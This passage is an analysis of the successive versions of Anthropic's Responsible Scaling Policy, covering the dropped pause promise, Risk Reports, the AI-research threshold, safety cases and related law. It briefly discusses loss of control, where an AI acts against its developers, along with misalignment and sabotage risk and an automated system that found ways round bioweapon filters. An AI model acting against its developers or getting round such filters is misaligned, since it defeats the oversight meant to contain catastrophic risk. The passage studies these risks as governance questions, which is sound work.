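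The policy also had an escape clause in a footnote. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would also have to make a serious effort to persuade the American government to act. The second condition was much more likely to be met, because rivals with somewhat weaker safeguards are common in the industry and an emergency of the first kind is a remote possibility.

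These are the main changes to the promise and to the checks on it:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause, with a narrow escape clause |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider escape clause, full tests every six months instead of three, new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
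| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more general promise to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | An oversight trust may demand outside review of risk reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | New definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Each revision had a reason. Before version 2.0, for example, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and in one area it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic (2026) says on the policy's web page that these lapses posed minimal risk and that rushing tests makes them worse. But it resolved both problems by relaxing the rule. A company that writes, interprets and enforces its own rule can always resolve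 problems this way, even when it acts in good faith.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It moved the more demanding safeguards to its recommendations for the industry, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model, which the old policy had required at ASL-4.

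Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which in practice means one that could dramatically speed up AI research. First, if Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if every competitor with such a model can already make a strong argument that the risk is contained, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

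Neither promise applies in a close race where at least one competitor is careless. In the race models described earlier, close and hostile rivals take the largest risks, so the promises lapse when people would most need them.

Readers asked whether Anthropic had ruled out pausing in other cases, and in version 3.1 it clarified that it had not. It now says it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even where no rule requires one. It has since done so. It delayed training for six weeks, as mentioned earlier, and is holding back the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. These decisions show that a company can pause without having promised to, but planners need a fallback they can count on in advance, and nobody could have counted on these pauses.

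### Rivals that would not wait

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic said in February 2026 that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

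The argument against a long pause by one company is strong. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A company that stopped for a year would probably lose its lead.

The argument is weaker against a short pause. In Gan's model, described earlier, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because it can no longer copy the leader's new ideas. The argument also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the front. That may be true, but every developer has an interest in believing the same about itself and can use that belief to justify carrying on.

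### A rule that rewarded not looking

Anthropic's other reason is that the old policy discouraged honesty. A company that declared a threshold crossed had to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to declare it.

A simple model shows how this works. Let D be what it costs the company to declare a threshold crossed, and L what it would lose by failing to declare a real crossing. If the company thinks the model has crossed with probability p, declaring pays only when

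pL > D, which gives p > D / L

Suppose L is 100. If the company loses 10 by declaring a crossing, it declares as soon as it thinks a crossing is 10 per cent likely. If declaring means a pause that loses it 60, it waits until it is 60 per cent sure. A stricter required response therefore makes the company slower to admit a crossing.

Anthropic is right that its old, strict rule gave it a bad incentive, but this does not show that the new, softer rule is safer. Suppose the company's estimates of the chance that a model has crossed the line are accurate and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. It will then declare 64 per cent of real crossings under the strict rule and 99 per cent under the soft one. But a declaration under the soft rule leads only to a report, so the soft rule protects people better only if a report does at least 65 per cent as much good as a pause. Another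 remedy for the bad incentive would have been to let someone outside the company decide when a model had crossed the line.

### The charge of a broken promise

Many people had understood the policy as binding. GovAI reports complaints that Anthropic made the commitment look firmer than it was, and agrees that the company gave that impression and failed to correct it. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, lists version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt Anthropic, along with its enormous purchases of computing power. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei answered by listing decisions that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Those decisions are evidence of good intentions, but they do not address the criticism about the pause.

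Anthropic can argue in its defence that the escape clause was public and made every commitment conditional in principle, and that it had always said it would revise the policy. Critics can reply that people expected it to revise the details, not remove the central promise, and that a promise its maker can cancel when it becomes inconvenient is only a statement of present intentions.

The text of Anthropic's promise to pause did not bind the company, but the promise still had some force, because breaking it would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and perhaps brought in regulators. Some people joined Anthropic, or opposed it less, because they expected it to stop in time. They underestimated the chance that the promise would fail.

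Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's analysis, compare three things that Anthropic could have done if it could not build the required safeguards:

| Option | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Keep the promise and pause | Anthropic falls behind and, in its own view, can do less for safety |
| Keep the promise and use the escape clause | Anthropic has a reason to argue that its models add little risk, even when they add a lot |
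| Drop the promise, explain why, and publish more | Anthropic is honest about what it will do, but is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks |

They prefer the last option, although their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative. They worry less than others about losing the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. But they fear that other companies will weaken their commitments without becoming more open.

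Their comparison of the three options is persuasive, but Anthropic had others. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or a board vote before releasing any model above a certain capability. It could also have promised a pause of, say, two months, which would have been much less of a burden than an open-ended one. Its recent six-week delay suggests that a company in its position can tolerate some delay.

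Amodei has since offered a more general assurance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how he would find this out. Amodei does not specify in advance any observation that would lead Anthropic to stop.

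### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

In place of the pause, Anthropic relies mainly on public reporting. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which covers its released models and any internal ones that add significant new risks. In each report, Anthropic has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify continuing.

Anthropic may conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and continue anyway. If its reason is partly that other companies' models would be dangerous even if Anthropic stopped, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Anthropic must also describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. An open admission that the danger is high would be useful to governments, though GovAI doubts that it would cause as much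 alarm as a pause.

Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must get an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions, and Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. A change in April 2026 strengthened this check by also letting the Trust demand a review and requiring its approval of the reviewers. Since July, however, Anthropic has had to give the complete report to only 200 employees, rather than to all staff with ordinary clearance. It says it made this change to protect secrecy as the company grows, but it had relied on employees to object if the public version hid too much.

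The other replacement is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of non-binding goals described earlier. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows how the first ones turned out:

| Goal | Target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished three days early |
| Find ways round its own filters better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Finished in October 2026 |
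| Study of extreme security for its research | 15 May, later 30 September 2026 | Broadly finished, without the planned work on physical security |
| Keep models in line with their published principles | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |

For the second result, Anthropic built an automated system to look for weaknesses in its filters against biological weapons and compared it with people competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, which covered eight questions and three generations of filters. It took a day or two instead of weeks or months.

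The last goal concerned alignment, the problem with the least proven solutions. Anthropic kept its principles up to date but did not test its arguments about alignment as thoroughly as it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the principles, because the check had found nothing that other reviews missed. Anthropic retired the goal 18 days after the target date.

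Public goals therefore seem to have made Anthropic finish work that it knew how to do. They have done less for a problem that may have no solution yet, which is the situation the promise to pause was meant for. When Anthropic misses a goal, it posts an explanation on a web page while AI capability keeps rising.

### A threshold that is hard to pin down

Anthropic's remaining promises depend heavily on one threshold, the point at which AI dramatically speeds up AI research. Its definition has changed repeatedly.

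Under version 2.1, the first warning level was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. For such a model, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had identified the risks of misaligned behaviour and reduced them to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the warning level, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the level and kept only a higher one. A trigger cannot serve as a fallback if it is removed as models approach it, though the timing does not prove that Anthropic removed this one to avoid reaching it.

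Since July 2026, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Because progress compounds, doubling its speed squares the yearly gain. If computing power and better methods each normally contribute a threefold gain, a normal year brings a ninefold gain and a year at double speed brings an 81-fold gain.

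The second test measures the overall speed of progress, not AI's contribution to it. If progress without AI would have slowed to half its old rate, and automation doubles it, the overall speed is unchanged and the threshold is not crossed, even though half the pace now depends on AI. Anthropic chose this measure deliberately because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady trend may simply continue. That is defensible for this purpose, but the test would miss a company whose staff had already handed much of the work to AI and could no longer check it.

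METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past is close to the AI self-improvement threshold, though METR may not have measured quite the same thing. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company has told investors that no current model has crossed the threshold, but future models may soon. It also told them that it did not always notice a significant acceleration immediately in the past. Anthropic is considering another change to the policy, this time to keep people in control of how it develops new models.

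### Twelve frameworks compared

Anthropic's policy was no vaguer than most. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. A company that fully met every criterion would have scored 100 per cent.

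The overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and Anthropic's was the highest. The median score was only 6 per cent on measures against loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it. SaferAI found that companies tended to promise to develop such safeguards instead of specifying them. This leaves the "then" part of an if-then commitment undefined, so a company that has promised to have safeguards ready can decide later what would count.

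The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. The standard is also demanding, since older industries wrote their rules after decades of accidents. But strict marking alone cannot explain a median of 6 per cent, because companies did much better in other areas. The score is low largely because nobody can describe in detail a safeguard that researchers have not invented.

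The scores predate version 3.0. Under the same criteria, Anthropic might now gain marks for its Risk Reports and lose some for dropping its promise to pause and the more demanding security standard.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal, described earlier, would make structured safety documents a condition for continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. The developer would have to argue that the work is safe before continuing, whereas an if-then commitment lets work continue unless a test shows danger.

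The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that 20 training runs are planned, that four of them would produce a dangerous model, and that the evidence is clear in half of the dangerous cases and half of the safe ones:

| | Dangerous runs that go ahead | Safe runs that have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only if danger is clear | 2 | 0 |
| Go ahead only if safety is clear | 0 | 8 |

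The second rule stops every dangerous run, but it also delays half of the safe ones. A company under commercial pressure will be tempted to call unclear evidence clear. Anthropic's experience is a warning. Since 2024 it had required a positive argument that each model was well short of its thresholds, and that argument became more subjective as models improved.

It also matters who writes a safety case and who can reject it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that alignment researchers' work on safety cases has significant limitations, even where it draws on older industries, and that the field should rebuild it on those industries' methods. An aircraft maker can support its argument with long records of how parts fail, and an unconvinced regulator can ground the aircraft. An AI developer has no such record for a model more capable than any before it, and under a voluntary rule it approves its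 own argument.

Anthropic's latest *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already looks much like a safety case. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims. One is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". Another is that if such misalignment exists, the company is only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on the first of these claims, which is based partly on experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as it grows, and such a change would weaken that evidence. Claude, one of the models whose risks the report assesses, also reviewed the assessment, and the report includes its review.

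The format makes such weak points easy to find, but no rule requires Anthropic to stop if a claim fails.

### What the law requires

Some laws now require companies to keep such promises, though mostly in a limited sense. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for a violation. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company can therefore avoid a fine by withdrawing a promise before breaking it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar approach.

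The promise may also have been outside the document that Anthropic uses to meet its legal duties. That document is its Frontier Compliance Framework, and Anthropic describes its separate Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Calvin complains that the compliance framework is weaker and contains nothing binding about models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, SB 53 would not have enforced the promise to pause even while Anthropic still made it.

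European rules come closer to requiring a pause. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a code of practice sets out how they can comply. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to continue with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can set them loosely.

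Amodei now wants American legislation that goes further. Under his proposal, Mathur reports, government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as release. Zvi supports much of this but worries that companies could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without revealing much. A power to block training would be harder to get around with paperwork. It would also answer Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone, at least among American companies, because a regulator could make all of them wait.
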